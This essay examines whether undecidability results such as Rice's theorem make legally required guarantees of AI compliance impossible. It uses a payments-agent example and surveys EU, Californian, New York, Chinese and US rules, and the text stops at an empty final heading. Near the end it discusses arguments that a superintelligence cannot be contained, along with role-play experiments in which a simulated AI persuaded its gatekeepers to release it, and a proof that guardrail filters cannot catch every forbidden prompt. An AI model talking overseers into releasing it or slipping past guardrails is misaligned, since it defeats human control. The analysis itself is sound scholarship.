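# What undecidability results imply for legally required guarantees about AI behaviour

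## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. The undecidability of the halting problem, which grew out of work in the 1930s, means that no procedure can determine for every computer program whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Both results are proved, and they have entered legal debate because laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require companies to show how their systems will behave. If no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will obey a given rule, then a law that requires predictable or provably compliant AI may require something impossible. Some lawyers and computer scientists conclude that it does. Whether they are right depends on the exact content of the theorems,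 especially the words "every possible program".

### Programs and questions about programs

An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can carry out step by step, without judgement. A program is an algorithm written in a programming language. It is therefore a finite piece of text, and one program can take the text of another as its input, as virus scanners do.

Many questions about programs have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a program has more than a thousand lines or whether it ever stops. An algorithm decides such a question if, given the text of any program, it returns the right answer after a finite time. The question is *undecidable* if no algorithm does this. The algorithm may take a million years over each program, but the same algorithm must handle infinitely many programs, including any written to defeat it. The definition also assumes that programs have no fixed limit on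 time or memory. Physical computers do have such limits, and the section on actual AI systems discusses what difference this makes.

### Why no program can decide halting

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the usual proof, which begins by supposing that somebody has written a halting checker, H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly returns "stops" or "runs for ever".

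Given H, a programmer can write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p as input. D runs H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs for ever".

When D runs on its own text, it stops if H returned "runs for ever" and loops if H returned "stops". H is wrong in either case, so no H can be right about every program. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to any improved version of H as well.

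The proof shows that no program can compute the function T, which assigns "true" to every program that terminates and "false" to every other. The function itself exists, because every program either terminates or does not, whether or not anybody can find out which. In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of the proof only a few lines long in *The Computer Journal* and concluded that T itself cannot exist. H. G. ApSimon wrote in to object, and the historian of computing who writes online as egdaylight sides with ApSimon. The distinction also applies to legal rules. An AI system either will break a rule or will not, even though the theorem rules out a general method of finding out which.

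Turing's (1936) *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the paper usually credited with the result, does not discuss halting, and its machines run for ever by design. Turing proved, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar argument about halting to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They recommend saying that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because each problem can be translated very easily into the other. The printing problem is arguably the better one for legal purposes, because "Will this machine ever print this symbol?" has the same form as "Will this system ever take this forbidden action?"

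If a program stops, this can be confirmed by running it until it does, but if it never stops, the wait never ends. A class of programs is *confirmable* when some procedure eventually returns "yes" for every member and never for a non-member, though the procedure may run for ever on non-members. The programs that stop are therefore a confirmable class. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains why the programs that run for ever are not. If both classes were confirmable, one could alternate between steps of the two procedures until one of them returned "yes", and this would decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

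### Rice's theorem

A *property of behaviour* (computer scientists call this a semantic property) depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written. If two programs behave identically, either both have the property or neither does. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, so halting is a typical case.

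Let φ_p be the function that program p computes. It maps each input to the output that p returns, and is undefined on inputs where p runs forever. Let C be any set of functions that contains φ_p for at least one program p but not for all programs. Then no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program p and decide whether φ_p belongs to C. (Rice's own statement concerns the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has, since the answer is then the same for every program. Rice also interpreted the result more strongly, as meaning that no general method can extract any information at all about a program's output from the program itself.

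Many properties of a program's text, by contrast, are decidable. An algorithm can count a program's lines or search for a particular instruction by reading to the end. Some textual properties also guarantee something about behaviour. For example, a program that contains no payment instruction will never make a payment. But a program that does contain one may still never pay, because the instruction may be in a branch that never runs. Rice's theorem therefore applies to the behavioural rule "never pays" but not to the textual test "contains no payment instruction", which can give different results for programs that behave identically.

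### The payments agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, as well as producing text. The running example from here on is a payments agent that pays a firm's invoices and has one rule: it must never pay more than 10,000 euros without human approval.

Suppose a company offers regulators a *universal test* for the payment rule, meaning a procedure that always finishes and gives the right verdict on every possible agent. Take any program Q at all and write the following agent around it:

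*Run program Q. If Q ever stops, pay 50,000 euros without approval.*

The programmer can write this agent without understanding Q, by pasting Q's text into a template. If Q halts, the agent makes the forbidden payment. If Q runs for ever, the agent never gets past its first instruction, so it pays nobody and obeys the rule. A universal test for the payment rule would therefore determine whether Q halts. Since Q could be any program, the test would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The argument only requires that the agent can be submitted for testing, not that anyone runs it.

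This manoeuvre is called a reduction, and it works for other rules too. If a program that runs for ever without doing anything visible obeys the rule, we can choose a program B that breaks it and write the agent "run Q silently; if Q stops, behave like B". The agent breaks the rule exactly when Q stops. If the silent program breaks the rule instead, we choose a B that obeys it, and the agent obeys the rule exactly when Q stops. This is essentially a proof of Rice's theorem. Rice wrote only about the values that functions return, whereas a payment is an action in the world. Pérez-Acle proves the corresponding result for programs judged on the sequence of actions an observer can see.

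The argument also applies to a more practical agent than the one in the example, which no firm would buy because it may hang on its first instruction and never pay a bill. Such an agent could handle every invoice correctly and then, after the nth invoice, run Q from the beginning for n steps. If Q has stopped by then, the agent pays 50,000 euros without approval. This agent deals with each invoice in a finite time and, if Q runs for ever, always behaves correctly. Whether it obeys the rule over an unending stream of invoices still depends on whether Q ever stops. Rice anticipated this point in the last section of his 1953 paper, which shows that the theorem holds even if the checker has to be right only about programs that always return an answer. It also holds under a further restriction to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those one can compute using only loops whose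 length is fixed before they begin.

### A short agent whose compliance nobody knows

Reductions can leave the impression that the trouble lies in some monstrous, unreadable Q. Pérez-Acle gives an example that fits on two lines. In terms of the payments agent it becomes:

*Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. If one of them is not the sum of two prime numbers, pay 50,000 euros without approval.*

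Anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand this agent completely. It obeys the payment rule if and only if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach proposed this conjecture to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742, and nobody has proved or refuted it. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so a regulator who tested the agent by running it would see nothing wrong for a very long time. Pérez-Acle ran such a program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test for the even numbers up to 2,000,004. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million, failed at step 1,001, which showed that the test could catch violations if they came early enough.

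新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra of a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture would imply this result, since a prime has exactly one prime factor. The result does not imply the conjecture, because numbers such as 8 and 12 also have an odd number of prime factors (three each) but are not prime. An agent that searched for a counterexample to the weaker statement would now be provably compliant, but whether the Goldbach agent is compliant remains open.

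A formal proof could one day settle whether the Goldbach agent will ever pay, but only if it proves the right statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a formula that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but treats subtraction in a way that makes the pair 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. Proof-checking software correctly accepted the proof, since the formula is true as written, but that proof has no bearing on whether the agent will pay.

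### Three virtues that no checker can combine

A regulator would like three things from a procedure that examines agents before they go into use. It should be *sound* (it never approves a system that breaks the rule), *complete* (it approves every system that obeys the rule), and certain to finish. A procedure with all three properties would correctly decide whether any given system obeys the rule. Rice's theorem shows that no such procedure exists for the rules it covers, so the regulator must give up at least one property, and who bears the consequences depends on which one.

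A regulator that gives up soundness could run each agent in a simulated environment for a fixed time and approve those that behave. This test always ends and approves every agent that obeys, but it also approves agents that first commit a violation after the test is over. How often this happens depends on where the agents come from. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random small programs, of which about 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among the longest violators in the sample, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%, and a test of 16 steps wrongly passed 2.9%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no violators of any length. Random programs are not designed to hide violations, but a programmer who knows how long the test lasts can make an agent wait until it is over. The figures are therefore reassuring about accidental violations but provide almost no assurance against deliberate cheating.

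A regulator that gives up completeness instead will never approve a violator but will reject some agents that would have complied. That loss falls on the *provider*, the person or company legally responsible for the system. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for loading small extension programs into an operating system's core, already works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. The loss can be small in practice. When Pérez-Acle applied sound methods to all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, the methods certified 98.2% of them on the question of forbidden actions and made no mistakes.

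No amount of improvement will bring the loss to zero, though, and for any particular sound checker one can write down an agent that it wrongly refuses:

*Run the checker on this agent's own text. If the checker approves, pay 50,000 euros without approval. Otherwise do nothing.*

By a theorem of Kleene's, a program can obtain its own text. If the checker approved this agent, the agent would make the forbidden payment and the checker would not be sound. A sound checker therefore does not approve it, so the agent never pays and is compliant but uncertified. The agent need not be much longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers, and each was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker. A regulator could add the agent to an approved list by hand, but the checker and its list together form a new checker, and a new agent of the same kind defeats it.

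The remaining option is to give up the guarantee that the checker always finishes. This allows a sound and complete checker for some rules, but not for the payment rule. If the rule were that an agent must at some point send a test message to its auditor, the regulator could run each agent and approve it when the message arrived, so every compliant agent would eventually be approved. But a sound and complete checker for the payment rule would confirm the class of agents that never make the forbidden payment. By the reduction above, it would also confirm the class of programs that never stop, which is not confirmable. A regulator who runs every agent indefinitely will eventually catch every violator, but some compliant agents will never get a verdict, which for a firm waiting for permission to sell its product is little different from a refusal.

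### What the theorem leaves open

Undecidability applies to questions about infinitely many programs, not to a question about one agent, so these results do not show that any particular program is beyond proof. For a single agent, an algorithm that always prints "obeys" or one that always prints "breaks the rule" must be correct. Nobody may know which, but this is ordinary ignorance, and people can sometimes resolve it. Rice added this qualification immediately after stating the theorem's strongest reading: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

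It may be simple to prove that an ordinary payments agent never sends more than 10,000 euros without a valid approval. Suppose that only one routine in the system can send money, and that before sending a payment it checks the amount and stops if a payment over the limit has no valid approval. If nothing else in the system can alter that routine or forge an approval, the agent obeys the rule whatever the rest of its code does. The proof takes a paragraph, and it holds for this agent even though the same reasoning would fail for some others.

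Hard cases can sometimes be settled too. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement that a computer can test one whole number at a time, so it can also be used to define an agent that pays 50,000 euros if it finds a counterexample. For more than a century and a half, nobody could have certified that agent. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and that the proof has since passed computer checking. The agent is now provably compliant, although the halting problem remains undecidable.

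Suppose an agent searches through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics for a proof that the agent itself obeys the payment rule, and makes the forbidden payment if it finds one. This is the earlier self-checking agent with proof search as the checker. If the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds, so the agent obeys the rule but the axioms cannot prove that it does. This argument is itself a proof that the agent obeys, but it relies on the extra assumption that the axioms prove only true statements. Every fixed set of trustworthy axioms leaves some compliant agents uncertified, although a further assumption can certify any one of them.

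## What laws and proposed laws require of AI behaviour

Rice's theorem rules out a universal test for the payment rule, so it is a direct obstacle only to laws that depend on such a test. Most laws don't obviously depend on one. A legislature that wants to stop unapproved payments can make four different demands, and any of them could include the sentence "the agent must never pay more than 10,000 euros without human approval".

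### Four kinds of demand

An *obligation of result* makes the provider responsible for an outcome, whatever care it took. If the payments agent sends 50,000 euros without approval, the provider has broken the law, however thorough its tests were. This duty doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. It can even cover the Goldbach agent, whose compliance nobody knows, because the provider is in breach only if and when the agent makes the forbidden payment.

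An *obligation of means* requires a stated degree of care. After the 50,000-euro payment, a court would ask how the provider had tested the agent, whether it had restricted the agent's access to the bank account, and how it had responded to earlier warnings. If the provider took the required care, it is not in breach, even though the money is gone. Carelessness may be a breach even before anything goes wrong. French lawyers have drawn this distinction for about a century. Their usual example is the doctor, who owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure.

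Under a *duty to demonstrate*, the provider must show, before or during use, that its particular agent meets a requirement. Because the provider decides which agent to build, it can choose one that is easy to reason about, such as an agent whose payments all pass through a single checking routine. How hard the duty is to meet depends on the requirement and on what counts as showing that the agent meets it. Proving mathematically that the agent will never make a forbidden payment is much harder than producing test records that support an acceptably low risk.

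A legislature could also order an authority to have a universal test, but no authority could comply with such an order for the payment rule. A law that requires a regulator to examine each agent and decide whether to allow it does not require a universal test, because the regulator can refuse an agent it cannot understand and the law can allow for some mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but it can serve as an example of what the duties would mean in practice.

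Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers. Its preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

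The postponement did not change the wording of the main requirements, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on transparency, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 15* on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" and put controls on those "that cannot be eliminated", which presupposes that some risk will remain. The article covers only risks that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider of a payments agent might decide in advance how many forbidden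 payments it would accept in 100,000 simulated invoices. Even if it set that number at zero, passing the test would not rule out a later violation. Article 9 therefore imposes an obligation of means, and a fairly flexible one, since it sets no numerical limit for "acceptable" risk.

The wording of Article 15 comes closer to a demand for predictability. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". However, this means consistently maintaining the appropriate level. If the provider declares that the agent reads 99.5% of invoices correctly, and the figure stays at 99.5% year after year, the agent performs consistently in this sense, even though nobody can tell beforehand which invoices it will misread. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to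 errors and faults. The requirement that systems "shall be resilient" against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities has no such qualification, but the next sentence requires only technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and aims to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission must encourage under Article 15. Until someone settles how to measure robustness and how much of it is enough, a provider cannot be sure what "appropriate" robustness requires. This difficulty for companies comes from vague standards and has nothing to do with undecidability.

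The transparency duty in Article 13 is also statistical where it concerns prediction. A system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The instructions must state the accuracy "which can be expected" and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. The payments agent's provider would give an error rate and might warn that a supplier could split one large bill into several small ones to stay under the limit. The provider would not have to predict what the agent will do with each invoice.

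Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, to "prevent or minimise" risks. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it with a button or something similar. The article is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing, migration, border control or asylum where this requirement is considered disproportionate under the law. Like the payment rule, the two-person rule forbids action before human approval. But it restricts what the deployer does with an output, whatever the AI produces, so an ordinary lock in the deployer's software can enforce it.

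Under Article 11, as amended in 2026, the provider must write technical documentation that will "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with all these requirements and give the authorities what they need to assess it. Because the requirements rely on words like "acceptable" and "appropriate", demonstrating compliance does not take a proof of good behaviour. The provider of the payments agent would have to show that it had found the risk of unapproved payments, reduced it as far as feasible and tested the result, but not that such a payment can never happen. Under the Act, a provider that follows the official European technical standards is presumed to comply, as far as those standards cover the requirements. The 2026 amendments also treat some systems that meet a separate EU law on product cybersecurity as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

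The legislature dealt most directly with the problem of forbidding an outcome in two bans that the same amendments added to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. On their own, these bans would impose an obligation of result, and the company behind a general image generator could break the law because one user found a clever prompt. Even for material this harmful, a further paragraph imposes only an obligation of means on providers that do not intend their systems to produce it. Such a provider is in breach only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they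 match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

Some duties fall on the makers of the underlying models rather than the makers of finished systems. Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, which could do large-scale damage. The European Commission's preliminary view is that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this classification, so the model inside a payments agent may be covered although the agent itself is not high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. Until European standards exist, providers can demonstrate compliance by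 following an approved code of practice. Those who follow neither a code nor the standards must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Article 55 thus again combines an obligation of means with a duty to demonstrate compliance.

### California's retreat from "exclude the possibility"

Early drafts of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 came closer to demanding a guarantee. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks. The early version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defined a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

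Excluding a possibility is close to guaranteeing that it won't happen, and only the word "reasonably" makes the requirement weaker than a guarantee. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made the requirement harder to meet by having developers consider the question before training and leave a margin for changes that people might later make to the model. Before training there is no finished program to analyse, so even a perfect program checker would not have helped, and the developer would have had to extrapolate from earlier models. The amended draft softened the requirement by renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption" and authorising developers to assess whether they qualified, rather than requiring them to. A developer that did not qualify could still train its model under the bill's other duties.

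A later draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and expressly provided that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts that opponents nevertheless claimed developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophic harm, which a group of researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". They were right that nobody could meet such a standard, but the bill did not contain it. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped to get the phrase removed from the bill. It was replaced with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries and that probably demands less.

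Almost all the duties in the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 were obligations of means. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than 100 million dollars to train, and some costly modifications of them. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with at least 500 million dollars of damage. It also barred them from releasing a model if such a risk existed. A firmer duty required developers, before training, to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the models they controlled. This duty called for a particular mechanism, and an engineer can test whether the mechanism works without predicting everything the model might do.

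The bill also required each developer to write a safety and security protocol with objective requirements, detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Much of the audit would have concerned the company's conduct. If the protocol for a payments agent required 10,000 simulated invoices before each update, the auditor could count the simulations. The auditor would not have had to answer the harder question of whether the agent would always obey the payment rule. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version created no licensing regime and prohibited use "only in extreme cases involving unreasonable risks".

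Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings, and he did not complain that it demanded proof.

A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires less than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A similar law for the payments agent would require the provider to explain how it prevents unapproved payments and to do what it had promised. How good the promised precautions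 were would matter less than whether the provider took them.

SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". They also cut the maximum civil penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million. A developer that in good faith wrongly predicts a model's behaviour, after a reasonable investigation, has therefore not broken this rule. Critics of SB 1047 had said that its early provisions on perjury could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. As Brookings pointed out, perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false.

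### New York, China and the US government

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) was similarly softened. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and largely follows SB 53. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, do what they have published, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither version requires developers to prove how a model will behave.

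China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, come nearer to an obligation of result. They forbid the generation of content that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and the prohibition itself makes no exception for a provider that took reasonable care. But the measures also provide for cases where prohibited content appears anyway. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. If the payment rule worked this way, it would forbid every unapproved payment and also set out what the provider must do after one.

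The Chinese drafters also weakened a very ambitious requirement. Their draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, which is an obligation of means. Under the authorities' technical standard, providers test samples of a model's answers, so a model can pass with a small share of bad ones even though the legal prohibition has no such allowance.

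The US government's arrangement of June 2026 is difficult to classify because it sets no public standard of behaviour. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Access lets officials look for problems, but it does not require developers to show that there are none. Practice has been harsher than the order's wording. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that the result amounts to licensing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about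 the framework.

A licensing system without published criteria raises serious fairness concerns, because a company cannot know what it has to show. But such a system does not require a test that works for every possible model. Officials need only the power to decide about each model they review, and they may decide badly.

### Whether any enacted law demands proof

None of these enacted laws demands a mathematical proof of behaviour, complete predictability or a universal test. The EU AI Act and the Californian and New York statutes rely mainly on reasonable precautions, acceptable risk, documentation and disclosure. China's prohibition on illegal output is stricter about the outcome, but a provider can be liable for an outcome nobody could have predicted. The same is true of product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer can have to pay for the damage a defective product causes.

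The wording that comes closest to requiring proof is in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which provides that testing "shall ensure" that high-risk systems perform consistently and comply with the Act's requirements. Those requirements are for acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy, and the same article calls for tests to use probabilistic thresholds, which a provider can meet without excluding every failure. Reading "ensure" as a demand for proof would mean ignoring these surrounding paragraphs and requiring something testing can't deliver, since a violation can always come after the last test.

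Regulators could still apply these words strictly. A court might decide that the risk from some very dangerous system is acceptable only if the provider proves the system safe. This would be a demanding requirement, but it would apply to one system whose design the provider controls. The authority would need to be able to check the proof, but not to analyse every possible program.

### Proposals that ask for more

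Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed behavioural "red lines", things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross these lines. This duty is more demanding than the one in the EU AI Act, which requires evidence that the risk is acceptable. The developer of a payments agent, for example, would need evidence that the agent will never make an unapproved payment. Without that evidence, the developer could not release the agent and would have to bear the loss, even if the agent would in fact have behaved perfectly.

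The central question is then how much evidence is enough. Red lines that require high statistical confidence would be similar to existing safety law but stricter, while red lines that require mathematical proof would resemble proposals for "provably safe" AI.

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues (2025), covers a much wider range of behaviour. It argues that AI agents should be designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A payments agent of this kind would have to refuse an instruction to pay a bribe, even one of only 500 euros that a manager had approved. The payment limit is precise enough for a machine to check, but whether a payment is a bribe may depend on what the people involved intended, and lawyers who have seen all the evidence can still disagree about it.

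A duty to design agents in this way would be an obligation of means if the legislature required serious efforts to make them law-abiding. If it also required developers to show that an agent would never break any law, they would first have to translate a large body of law into a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check. For many laws, nobody knows how to do this. This problem would remain even if Rice's theorem were false, because a checker needs a definite rule to check against.

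The most recent of these proposals is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in November 2026. It outlines legislation that would require companies building the most advanced models to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. The legislation might also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

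This plan would give the authorities more power than any statute enacted in California or New York, but it would require less certainty than Russell's red lines. Outside testers would look for dangerous behaviour, and officials would act on an assessment of risk. Officials could block a training run because the evidence of safety was too weak, without having to show that the model would do harm. They would need a threshold for acceptable risk and a way to settle disputes about it, which the outline mostly leaves to the legislation.

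## The argument that guaranteed compliance is an incoherent demand

Red lines and law-following agents would require developers to show that a system will never do certain things. Some lawyers and computer scientists object that no legislature can coherently ask for this, because computability theory rules it out. Their reasoning differs in detail but comes down to five steps:

1. Compliance with a rule is a property of behaviour that some AI systems have and others lack.
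2. AI systems are programs of unrestricted power, so any program at all might be one.
3. By Rice's theorem, no universal test for compliance exists.
4. A law that guarantees compliance needs a universal test.
5. Such a law therefore demands the impossible.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The next section examines step 2, which is open to doubt because real computers have finite memory. But even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion depends on step 4, which is not a theorem of computability theory.

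Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, gives the most direct legal version of this argument. Brennan argues that developers and regulators have no procedure for determining in advance that an AI system, once in operation, will consistently conform to an ethical norm, because the halting problem means that no algorithm can do this for all AI systems on every allowed input. Brennan also doubts that the law can fill the gap, because it is unclear which liability rules should apply and how they would work in concrete cases, and because current legal proposals may themselves be too obscure to meet the norm of explicability. These doubts may be justified, but undecidability is not the reason for them. Even with a perfect test for forbidden payments, a court would still have to decide whether the provider, the firm or a supplier who sent a misleading invoice should bear a loss.

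Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll drew a narrower conclusion in *Trust But Verify*, a 2017 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. They used the halting problem to argue against general transparency mandates, which would require companies to disclose their algorithms for outsiders to check. No method can determine what every program will do from its text, so disclosure alone does not guarantee that outsiders can tell whether a program obeys the law. But Desai and Kroll denied that this excuses anyone. A company can design its software so that others can check it, as proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which Kroll co-wrote.

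The most dramatic version of this argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) argues that nobody could strictly contain such a machine, even in principle.

### Which rules the theorems cover

Rice's theorem applies to compliance only if compliance is a property of behaviour. An agent's behaviour must include its actions as well as its answers, so *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) treats a program as a function that maps each input to an output and a record of the program's actions. Whether an agent obeys the payment rule depends only on this function, so step 1 holds for that rule.

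Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, while many of the traits people want from AI depend on more than that. For example, one machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, while another gives the same answer without ever writing the secret. Both compute the same function, but someone watching the memory could learn the secret from the first. Speed can matter too. If a driverless bus has one second to avoid a cliff, a program that finds the right manoeuvre an hour later is useless, even if it computes the same function as a fast one. Fox concludes, contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem alone does not show that containment or morality is undecidable.

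Fox is right about the theorem, but this does not supply the missing test. The rule "obeys the payment rule and has an even number of lines" depends partly on a program's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Yet a test for this rule would also give a test for the payment rule, since anyone could add a blank line to an agent with an odd number of lines before testing it. Fox proves a related result about exceptions, which implies that compliance would still be undecidable if a law exempted three named violators from the payment rule. The earlier example of an agent that runs program Q for n steps after the nth invoice shows that time limits don't help either.

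A reduction from the halting problem can also prove undecidability without Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs Q in a form that never reveals the secret, then reveals the secret if Q stops. The program leaks exactly when Q stops, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs leak. Fox also expects containment to turn out undecidable, but partly because of role-playing experiments. In one series of five, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and talked his human gatekeepers into releasing it three times. These experiments are evidence that gatekeepers are easy to persuade, but they don't show what an algorithm can decide.

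Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a different argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that no fixed set of trustworthy rules of proof can establish every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev argues that, similarly, no set of guardrails can catch every prompt that a policy forbids. The proof uses statements of the form "no program of n characters or fewer outputs this prompt". Suppose a checker could confirm such a statement for some very large n. A short program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt. Storing n takes only a few digits, so the program would be shorter than n characters. Its output would therefore contradict the statement the checker had confirmed.

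The proof shows that every checker misses some truths about forbidden prompts, but these truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not whether the policy forbids the prompt. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a filter that catches every forbidden prompt by blocking all prompts, though such a filter is useless. The practical difficulty is to stop forbidden prompts while letting the others through, and for this Vassilev sensibly recommends continually searching for new attacks and regularly updating the guardrails.

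### "Every system" and "this system"

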